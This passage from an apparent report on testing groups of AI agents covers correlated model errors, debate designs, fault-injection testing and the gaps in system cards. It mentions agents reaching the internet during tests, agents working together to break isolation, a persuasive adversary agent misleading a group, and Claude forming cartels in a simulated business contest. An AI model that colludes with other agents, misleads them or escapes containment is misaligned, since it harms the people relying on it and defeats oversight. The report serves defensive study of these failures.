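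How much a second model helps depends on how often both are wrong on the same question. Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both are then right on 64 per cent of questions and both wrong on 4 per cent. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, the answers they agree on are right about 96 per cent of the time. But if both tend to get the same questions wrong, they might both be right on 75 per cent and both wrong on 15 per cent. With the same 60 per cent rate, their agreed answers would be right about 89 per cent of the time.

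The AI Village group already used models from different companies, and the invented contact list spread anyway. An operator with five models may also have to test and maintain five sets of defences, because Pulipaka and colleagues found that the best defence against false memories differed even between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Operators can also change how agents reach a decision. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents answer before they see one another's answers, speak in varying order, or include one agent whose job is to disagree. Hiding the first answers seems low-risk, since it takes little effort and preserves independent opinions. An agent told to disagree could do harm when the majority is right. In another study they cite, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. That agent was trying to mislead the others, a harsher test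 than honest disagreement, but the result shows how much influence a single dissenter can have.

### Testing the whole group

Both reports by Reid and colleagues recommend testing agents together, starting with a few in a closed environment and gradually adding more agents, tools and realism. The operator also introduces faults, such as a missing sub-agent, a corrupted message or two tools that contradict each other, to see whether the group contains the error or spreads it.

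There is good evidence that agents need to be tested as a group. Shen and colleagues found that some groups behaved worse than the same model did alone, and the off-switch game shows how agents that each pass a test can fail as a group. There is much less evidence that a group test predicts what happens in real use. Reid and colleagues themselves describe a wide gap between the simplified simulations that are practical for researchers and the systems that companies run.

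Testing for rare failures is expensive. An operator needs 299 independent runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of runs, and each run may involve dozens of agents working for hours. The operator would have to repeat at least some of these runs after changing a model or a prompt. SecureFlag lists a cheaper check: replaying recent actions in an isolated copy of the system before giving agents more authority. The replay makes the test realistic, but it can't show what the agents would do with authority they have never had.

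A test can also cause the harm it is meant to find. The Hugging Face attack and the UK AI Security Institute's incident both happened during tests that gave agents a route to the internet, by accident in the first case and by design in the second. A test of a group of agents therefore needs isolation that holds when the agents work together to break it, monitoring, and someone ready to act on what the monitoring finds.

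When several companies are involved, no single company can assemble the whole group of agents. Common rules can require joint tests in a shared environment. Without such rules, a company has to build stand-ins for the other agents, and the quality of its results depends on how accurately it guesses what those agents are like. Reid and colleagues suggest using copies of the company's own agent, which is easy but could hide the misunderstandings that arise between agents built by different people.

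Operators get little help from the system cards that developers publish with new models. Anderson found that, as of 26 August 2026, the only multi-agent tests in any system card were Vending Bench Arena, the simulated business competition in which Claude formed cartels, and basic tests of multi-agent abilities in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Cards published since then may contain more.

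More group tests in system cards would help operators choose a model, and might reveal that a model tends to collude with other agents or obey them. But developers can't test every arrangement in which their models will run, so an operator that adds a shared supplier file or a second payments agent has to test the new group itself.
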